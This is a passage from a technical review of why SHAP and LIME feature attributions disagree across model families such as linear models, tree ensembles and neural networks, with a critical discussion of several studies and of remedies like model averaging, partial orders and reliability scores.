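Thackshanaramana also repeated the comparison with LIME, which applies the same procedure to every model. The tree-tree correlation was 0.658 and the tree-linear correlation 0.580, a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.26 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of a local linear function to approximate every model, which reduces the differences between families. Applying the same procedure to every model could also have shrunk the gap. The two gaps also come from different data, because the LIME test covered only five datasets, none with more than 20 features.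 Computing the SHAP gap on those five datasets would show how much of the reduction is due to the change of method.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Another experiment by Thackshanaramana added neural networks. It compared XGBoost and random forests, logistic and ridge regression, and multilayer perceptrons, which are a basic type of neural network:

| Pair | Mean Spearman correlation | Share below 0.5 |
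|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The average correlation between linear and tree models is 0.525 here but 0.415 in the main study. The two analyses use different sets of models, which shows how much such averages depend on the models chosen.

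Thackshanaramana concludes that any difference in model family makes attributions disagree. But attributions from two neural networks agree hardly more than attributions from a neural network and a tree. If a network's attributions change a lot with its random starting point, this noise also lowers their agreement with those of every other model.

A standard correction for such noise divides the correlation between two families by the geometric mean of the correlations within them. This gives $0.509/\sqrt{0.552\times0.717}\approx0.81$ for neural networks and trees, 0.75 for linear models and neural networks, and 0.68 for linear models and trees. After the correction, neural networks and trees are the most similar pair, as one would expect, since both can represent interactions. These estimates are rough because the correction treats all disagreement within a family as random noise, and XGBoost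 and random forests also differ systematically.

### Correlated features and categories

In a case study of the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of Americans, Thackshanaramana examined 200 people who received the same prediction from XGBoost and logistic regression. The two models' top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost mostly emphasized marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression emphasized years of education, sex and age.

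Interactions might be one cause. But marital status, relationship and sex also overlap heavily in this dataset, where relationship can be "husband" or "wife", so the models could be dividing the same information among these features differently. Two studies from November 2026 also found large differences between model families and suggest further causes.

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) compares twelve model families that predict which tumor peptides trigger an immune response. The families fall into two groups that differ in which feature is most important. Linear discriminant analysis gives large attributions to the gene a peptide comes from. A decision tree gives the gene zero attribution and relies more on the HLA type, which describes the molecules that present peptides to immune cells.

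The neural networks are in the same group as the linear models. If the ability to represent interactions determined the grouping, they should be with the trees. The study instead groups the families by how they represent categories such as gene names. This suggests that data preparation can produce a lasting disagreement that looks like an effect of the model family. With only 199 peptides, however, chance may also play a large role.

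*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) averages each model's SHAP ranking of 47 features over many random seeds before comparing models, to separate disagreement between model families from retraining noise. The mean Jaccard similarity between two models' top-five lists was still only 0.44, about the value for two lists that share three features. Across the 15 pairs of models, the number of shared features ranged from one to five. Across the full rankings, logistic regression and a boosted tree ensemble agreed least.

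Averaging over seeds removes much of the random variation from training but not the effect of the limited dataset that all the models share. The remaining differences could therefore shrink with more data. In the study, correlations between seeds were 0.917 for the linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. The study attributes the lower values to the many near-zero features, whose order is noisy.

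### Retraining one type of model

Disagreement between families is easier to interpret when we know how much models within a single family disagree. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured both on three credit and insurance datasets. They trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, and kept the best 3%. For comparison, they trained the single best configuration 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They then explained the predictions for 1,000 people, using the same background rows and random draws for every model so that any differences in the explanations came from the models.

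The table shows how often two models in a set give different explanations under the interventional rule. Two top-three lists count as different if they contain different features or if a feature has a different sign. A contradiction means a feature in either list raises the risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

| Dataset | Top three differ, seed only | Top three differ, mixed models | Contradiction, seed only | Contradiction, mixed models |
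|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

Changing only the seed changed the top three features in a third to a half of cases, but it rarely reversed a feature's direction. Contradictions were 5 to 65 times as common in sets that mixed model families. The models in those sets also differed in their settings and training rows, which could also explain the increase. The experiment included no tree models.

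Brunet and colleagues also found that models could closely agree on a person's risk score even when their explanations differed. On two of the three datasets, uncertainty about the prediction was almost uncorrelated with the consistency of the explanations.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports experiments on neural networks that separately varied the initial weights, the order of the training data and the dropout pattern (which parts of the network training switches off at each step), with 100 networks in each case. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally led to the lowest overlap between the networks' most important features. On two image datasets, the differences between the three random elements were smaller. The experiments used gradient, occlusion and relevance-propagation methods, not SHAP.

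In the image experiments, agreement barely changed when the tolerance for accuracy widened from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so selecting only the most accurate networks did little to make their explanations agree. This is compatible with the theoretical bounds, which require similar scores, not just similar accuracy.

### Disagreement that depends on the settings

Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, found that even logistic regression can have several explanations on the same data. The experiment used the COMPAS data and a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients. For each of ten splits into training and test data, Bensmail fitted 1,000 logistic regressions with a penalty on large coefficients, varying the penalty setting $C$ from 0.01 (strongest) to 100 (weakest). The global SHAP values formed two clusters in every split, although accuracy was similar in both. When $C$ was fixed at 1, there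 was only one cluster.

The single cluster is expected because the fitting procedure is deterministic. With the same data and the same $C$, the experiment fitted the same model 1,000 times.

The two clusters are harder to interpret. Bensmail reports that both contain values of $C$ from the whole range and that runs with almost the same $C$ can be in different clusters. This kind of logistic regression has exactly one best solution for each $C$, and the solution changes smoothly with $C$, so the reported pattern is impossible if only $C$ varied. Either something else differed between the runs, or the recorded values of $C$ don't match the models.

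The models in the two clusters also predicted different probabilities of cancer. In one split, which Bensmail chose as an example of high disagreement, the predictions of the two clusters' representative models differed by more than 0.1 for 76 of about 170 test patients. These differences were not visible in the models' accuracy, which was similar, but they are enough to produce different explanations.

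Disagreement that comes from the penalty should disappear with more data. The fit adds the penalty once but sums the loss over every row, so at a fixed $C$ the penalty matters less as rows are added. With a hundred times more rows, $C=0.01$ would have about the same effect as $C=1$ has now. As the sample grows, all values of $C$ in the range lead to the same best logistic approximation, and the gap to a tree ensemble remains if that approximation differs from $f^*$.

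### Falling disagreement with a positive limit

The findings on sample size and on model families are compatible if disagreement has a part that shrinks and a part that stays. Suppose that the average squared disagreement between a linear model and a tree ensemble is

$$D(n)=0.5+\frac{100}{n}$$

after training on $n$ rows. The 0.5 is the limiting disagreement from the three-feature loan example, and $100/n$ stands for the effect of estimation errors. Compare this with two tree ensembles that approach the same function and have a disagreement of $150/n$:

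| Training rows | Linear and tree, $0.5+100/n$ | Tree and tree, $150/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.015 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0 |

Both pairs start with the same disagreement, and it falls at every step, so the Spearman correlation between sample size and agreement is 1 for both. The correlations that Poiret and colleagues report therefore cannot show whether disagreement approaches zero as data grows. Their evidence supports the claim that more data reduces disagreement among the models they tested, but not that it eliminates disagreement between model families.

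A comparison at a single sample size can't show whether disagreement vanishes with more data. A disagreement of 0.6 at 1,000 rows fits both $0.5+100/n$, which approaches 0.5 as the number of rows $n$ grows, and $600/n$, which approaches zero. Thackshanaramana's experiments show that trees and linear models disagree more than trees do among themselves at the sizes tested. The theory predicts that this difference would remain with more data, but these experiments did not test that prediction.

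*φ-Table* provides a small, related example. It summarizes a random forest's output with a linear model of its five most important features. Explaining more rows narrowed the confidence intervals for the coefficients. But on a bike-rental dataset the linear summary still fit poorly, because more rows make the coefficients more precise without making the forest linear.

With measurements at two or more training sizes, one can estimate the limit. If the shrinking part is proportional to $1/n$, doubling the sample halves it, so the limit is

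$$D(\infty)=2D(2n)-D(n).$$

In the linear-tree example, the disagreement is 0.6 at 1,000 rows and 0.55 at 2,000, so the estimate is 2 × 0.55 − 0.6 = 0.5. For the two tree ensembles, the disagreement is 0.15 at 1,000 rows and 0.075 at 2,000, so the estimate is 0.

The formula fails if disagreement shrinks more slowly. Suppose disagreement is $10/\sqrt n$ at $n$ rows. The values at 1,000 and 2,000 rows are then 0.32 and 0.22, and the formula gives a limit of 0.13 instead of the true limit of zero. An experiment therefore needs enough different sample sizes to estimate both the rate and the limit.

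## Which explanation to report when models keep disagreeing

If a linear model and a tree ensemble still disagree after millions of training rows, more data won't settle which explanation to report. The choice depends on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues distinguish between describing what a particular model does and learning how the features relate to the outcome in the world.

### Explaining the deployed model

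A rejected applicant usually wants to know about the model that made the decision, so two different explanations can both be correct, each for its own model. In the three-feature loan example, the applicant with missed payments, high debt and short job tenure has limiting attributions of (1.0, 0.5, 1.2) under the linear model and (1.5, 1.0, 1.2) under the tree ensemble.

If each bank rejects everyone with a positive score, the difference affects what an applicant must do to get a loan. At the bank with the tree ensemble, clearing the missed payments is enough, because it lowers the score from 3.7 to −0.3. At the bank with the linear model, fixing any one problem leaves the score above zero, so the applicant has to fix two. Advice based on the tree ensemble would mislead applicants at the second bank, even though the tree ensemble is closer to $f^*$.

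Chen and colleagues tested which value function suits this purpose. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set up to ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is set to its average. That is also a good reason to use the interventional rule here, since the applicant wants to know how the model would respond to a change. The test doesn't account for features that applicants can't change, such as their age.

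### Learning about the data

A researcher who wants to know what drives defaults needs more than a correct description of a model. In the squared-feature example, $f^*=x_1^2+0.5x_2$, the linear model's coefficient for $x_1$ approaches zero and its confidence interval narrows as the sample grows. More data would therefore make the researcher more confident that $x_1$ doesn't matter, although it matters more than $x_2$.

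The choice of value function can help with correlated features. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the 1,000 genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes by SHAP value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because lasso tends to select a few genes from a correlated group and the conditional value function spreads credit to the others. They also tried elastic net, a type of regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features, and found that it reflected the correlations better than lasso. Neither approach can recover a curve or an interaction that the model cannot represent.

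Researchers often use explanations of models to draw conclusions about data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME. They found 150 that used one of the methods, including 109 in top journals. Of the 150, 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data. Most of these conclusions were about whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, which of two features matters more, or which few features matter most. One paper used SHAP values to infer what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan services accordingly.

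Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated data where the true function was linear. SHAP and LIME often got the direction of an effect wrong, even when the features were independent and the model was accurate. Errors became more common as the number of features grew.

Part of the problem is that a SHAP value measures how far a feature moves one person's prediction from the average prediction, rather than the effect of increasing that feature. If each unit of debt adds 2 points of risk, an applicant whose debt is one unit below average has a SHAP value of −2 for debt. That value is correct, but someone who takes the minus sign to mean that debt lowers risk has the direction backwards. More data can't fix this, because the SHAP values of $f^*$ itself would fail the test in the same way. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its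 mean, which here gives −2/−1 = 2, the true effect. For a nonlinear function, this ratio generally varies from person to person.

They conclude that researchers should use these explanations to propose hypotheses and then test the hypotheses by other means.

### Averaging over models

One response to disagreement is to average the attributions of many models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose a method of this kind called DASH:

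1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose accuracy is close to the best.
3. From these, select up to 30 models that rely on different features.
4. Compute interventional SHAP values for each selected model and average them.

Independently trained boosted models differ in which of two correlated features they rely on more, and averaging cancels much of this arbitrary variation. Caraker and colleagues measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the global rankings from 50 repetitions of each procedure. On a breast cancer dataset with many strongly correlated features, stability was 0.376 for a single tuned model, 0.862 for an average over models that differed only in their seeds, and 0.925 for DASH. On simulated linear data with a feature correlation of 0.9, both kinds of averaging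 reached about 0.98, while a single model with about 15,000 trees reached 0.938.

The breast cancer runs all used the same training and test split, so they don't show how much the ranking would change with new patients. A separate experiment combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds. Compared with a single tuned model, DASH reduced the variation due to the model seed by 86% but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%. Averaging therefore mainly removes noise from training, and reducing the rest takes more data.

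Averaging can also attribute importance to the wrong feature. In a simulation with one feature that determined the outcome and another that was only correlated with it at 0.9, DASH assigned the second feature 8.9% of the total attribution, compared with 6.8% for a single tuned model. This is probably because, with only two features, DASH's limit leaves each tree with one, so some trees have to use the wrong one.

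Caraker and colleagues averaged only over XGBoost models. If the average includes several model families, it approaches a mixture of their limits. Because SHAP values are linear in the model, the average explanation is the explanation of the average model. If a share $w$ of the models is linear and the rest are consistent tree ensembles, the average approaches

$$w\,\phi(g)+(1-w)\,\phi(f^*),$$

where $g$ is the best linear approximation. For the applicant with all three problems, this gives:

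| Share of linear models | Missed payments | High debt | Short job tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The main reason for the rejection changes from missed payments to job tenure when more than 60% of the models are linear. More data makes each row of this table more precise but doesn't determine which row to use. The average describes a bank's decisions only if the bank makes them with the averaged model, and it is also further from the explanation of $f^*$ than the tree ensembles alone. Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH for checking whether the deployed model's rankings are trustworthy, while the bank continues to use a single model.

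### Keeping only the comparisons on which good models agree

One can leave disputed comparisons unranked instead of averaging the models' attributions. *Partial Order in Chaos* ranks one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set gives the first a larger absolute attribution. The method also drops any feature whose attribution is positive in some of these models and negative in others. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

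The paper illustrates this with five neural networks trained on a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have identical roles. For an input where both have the same value, four networks rank $x_2$ first and one ranks $x_1$ first. The averages are 4.65 and 3.90, which suggests a difference that doesn't exist. The network that ranks $x_1$ first is the second most accurate of the five, so there is no good reason to ignore it. The partial order puts both features above $x_3$, as all five networks do, and leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other.

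A partial order doesn't necessarily become more complete with more data. For linear regression, *Partial Order in Chaos* derives the exact range of attributions within the Rashomon set. If $\hat\omega$ contains the least-squares coefficients, a linear combination $a'\omega$ ranges over

$$a'\hat\omega\pm\sqrt{e}\,\sqrt{a'A^{-1}a},$$

where $e$ is how much a model's squared error may exceed the minimum, and $A$ contains the average products of the features. More rows make $\hat\omega$ and $A$ more precise, but the width of the range stays roughly the same if $e$ doesn't change.

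In the loan example, the linear coefficients for job tenure and missed payments are 1.2 and 1.0. With independent features, the difference between them can vary by up to $\sqrt{2e}$ in either direction, so all linear models in the set rank the two features in the same order only if $e$ is at most 0.02. If the two features had a correlation of 0.95, $e$ would have to be at most 0.001.

Even full agreement within one model family can be misleading. With a small enough tolerance, all good linear models rank job tenure above missed payments for the applicant with all three problems, while $f^*$ ranks them in the reverse order. *Partial Order in Chaos* covers additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but analyzes each family separately. Comparing the two limiting models in the loan example would preserve the statements that missed payments and job tenure each matter more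 than debt, but would leave the order of those two open.

More data can settle that order by excluding one of the models. The linear model's expected squared error is higher than that of $f^*$ by 1, the variance of the interaction. A large enough test set would reveal this difference, and any tolerance below 1 would then exclude the linear model. The explanations would still differ, but the researcher would have a reason to prefer one. The error has to be measured on scores because the models' labels can be identical, as in the fever-and-cough clinic.

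### Explaining each region separately

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, address disagreement between different explanation methods applied to one model. They compare SHAP with partial dependence, which counts only a feature's one-feature term, and with permutation importance, which counts each interaction in full for every feature involved. If each method's global importance is an average square, as in their definitions, the loan function $f^*$ gives:

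| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| High debt | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Short job tenure | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The three methods agree on job tenure, which isn't part of an interaction, and disagree on the other two features. For the linear model, all three give the values in the partial dependence column.

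One way to reduce the disagreement is to use a decision tree to split the data into regions where the model is closer to additive, then explain the model separately in each region, using only background rows from that region. For forests and boosted trees on six datasets, this made the three methods agree more than splits that ignored interactions did. On the Adult income data, the first split for the random forests separated married from unmarried people, and age and education affected the predictions differently in the two groups.

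The same approach doesn't automatically reduce disagreement between models. Suppose we split the loan applicants by whether they have high debt. Among those with high debt, $f^*$ becomes $0.5+2x_1+1.2x_3$, which has no interaction. The tree ensemble's attributions for the applicant with all three problems are (2, 0, 1.2), and the linear model's are (1, 0, 1.2). The average squared distance between the two models' explanations rises from 0.5 to 1, because SHAP no longer divides the interaction between two features.

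Removing the disagreement also requires fitting a separate linear model in each region. Each of these models would approach $f^*$ within its region, so the explanations would converge. But each model would have fewer rows to train on, and the explanation would compare the applicant only with others who have high debt. Splitting to reduce interactions wouldn't help with $x_1^2+0.5x_2$, where the disagreement comes from the curvature in $x_1$.

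### Reporting the interaction separately

Another option is to list the interaction as a separate item instead of dividing it among the features. For the applicant with all three problems, the limiting explanations are then:

| Term | Linear model | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| High debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short job tenure | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Missed payments and high debt together | 0 | 1.0 |

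The SHAP values differ for two features, but this list differs in only one row, which identifies the cause of the disagreement. The fever-and-cough models also differ in only one row. Both give 20 points to each symptom, and the tree gives another 20 to the combination.

With more data, each row approaches its own limit, so the remaining differences show which terms a model can't represent. The one-feature rows match here because the features are independent and their individual effects are straight lines. If the effects were curved or the features were correlated, those rows could differ too. A full list may also be too long for an applicant. Laberge and colleagues suggest showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side, so that readers can take a large difference as a sign of an interaction.

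### A reliability score for each person

Some people's explanations are more stable across models than others'. Thackshanaramana proposes to measure this with a reliability score, the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of $k$ models that give a person the same label:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x),\phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr).$$

If the score is above 0.7, the explanation counts as stable enough to report. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it is tentative, and the bank should disclose the uncertainty. Below 0.5, no single explanation counts as definitive, and Thackshanaramana suggests sending the case to a human reviewer. Computing the score requires no further training if the bank already has several candidate models.

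To validate the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four of the five models in the main study and checked whether the fifth agreed. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. This suggests that the score is informative, but the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, a limitation Thackshanaramana acknowledges. The paper also doesn't define agreement with the fifth model.

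A larger problem is the mix of models, since six of the ten pairs compare two tree ensembles. Suppose more data makes the tree ensembles agree perfectly, while each has a correlation of $r$ with the linear model. The score is then

$$R=0.6+0.4r,$$

which is above 0.7 whenever $r$ is above 0.25. For the applicant with all three problems, $r=0.5$ and the score is 0.8. The bank would report the explanation as stable even though the linear model and the tree ensembles give different main reasons. The score can thus rise with more data while the disagreement between the two families stays the same.

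The validation has the same weakness. In four of the five possible tests, the held-out model and three of the four models behind the score are tree ensembles. When the linear model is held out, all four remaining models are tree ensembles. Judging by the average correlations in the main study, the score would then average 0.66, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 in the other tests, even though the linear model agrees least with the rest. Reporting average correlations within and between model families separately would avoid this problem.

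### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Agreement is informative if the models would probably have made different mistakes. If two models chose their top feature at random from 20, they would agree only 5% of the time. Agreement between different model families can be even more informative. When the features are independent and a linear model and a consistent tree ensemble have nearly the same SHAP values, their scores must also be nearly the same up to a constant, so $f^*$ is close to linear. Similar rankings are not enough, because they can hide a large interaction. Experiments also provide some support. Ragodos and colleagues found that averaging explanations over accurate models brought them closer to the true effects, though not all the way.

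But models that miss the same effect also agree. If $f^*$ is $x_1^2+0.5x_2$, all linear models would show $x_1$ as unimportant, and more data would strengthen their agreement. Tree ensembles can miss an interaction, as a linear model does, until they have enough data to find it. The disagreement that then appears is a sign that the ensembles have improved.

Stable explanations can also come from poor models, and Caraker and colleagues warn that a stable consensus from such models may be an incorrect ranking. In their simulations, random forests were about as stable as DASH (0.978 versus 0.977) but had a much larger prediction error (0.957 versus 0.591).

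Making models simpler can produce agreement. Laberge and colleagues describe earlier work that trained neural networks so that different explanation methods would agree, and this training tended to make the networks more linear. They also acknowledge that their method assumes more agreement is better, whereas other researchers use disagreement to detect irregularities in a model or its data.

Prediction error on new data can reveal some mistakes that models share. For $x_1^2+0.5x_2$, a good tree ensemble would have a squared error about 2 lower than any linear model. But if losing a job causes both missed payments and defaults, and the dataset doesn't record job losses, even the most accurate models will attribute defaults to missed payments. Their predictions may be as good as the recorded features allow, so neither their agreement nor their accuracy would reveal the problem. Researchers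 would have to record job losses or run an experiment, because more rows with the same features would only produce the same explanation.
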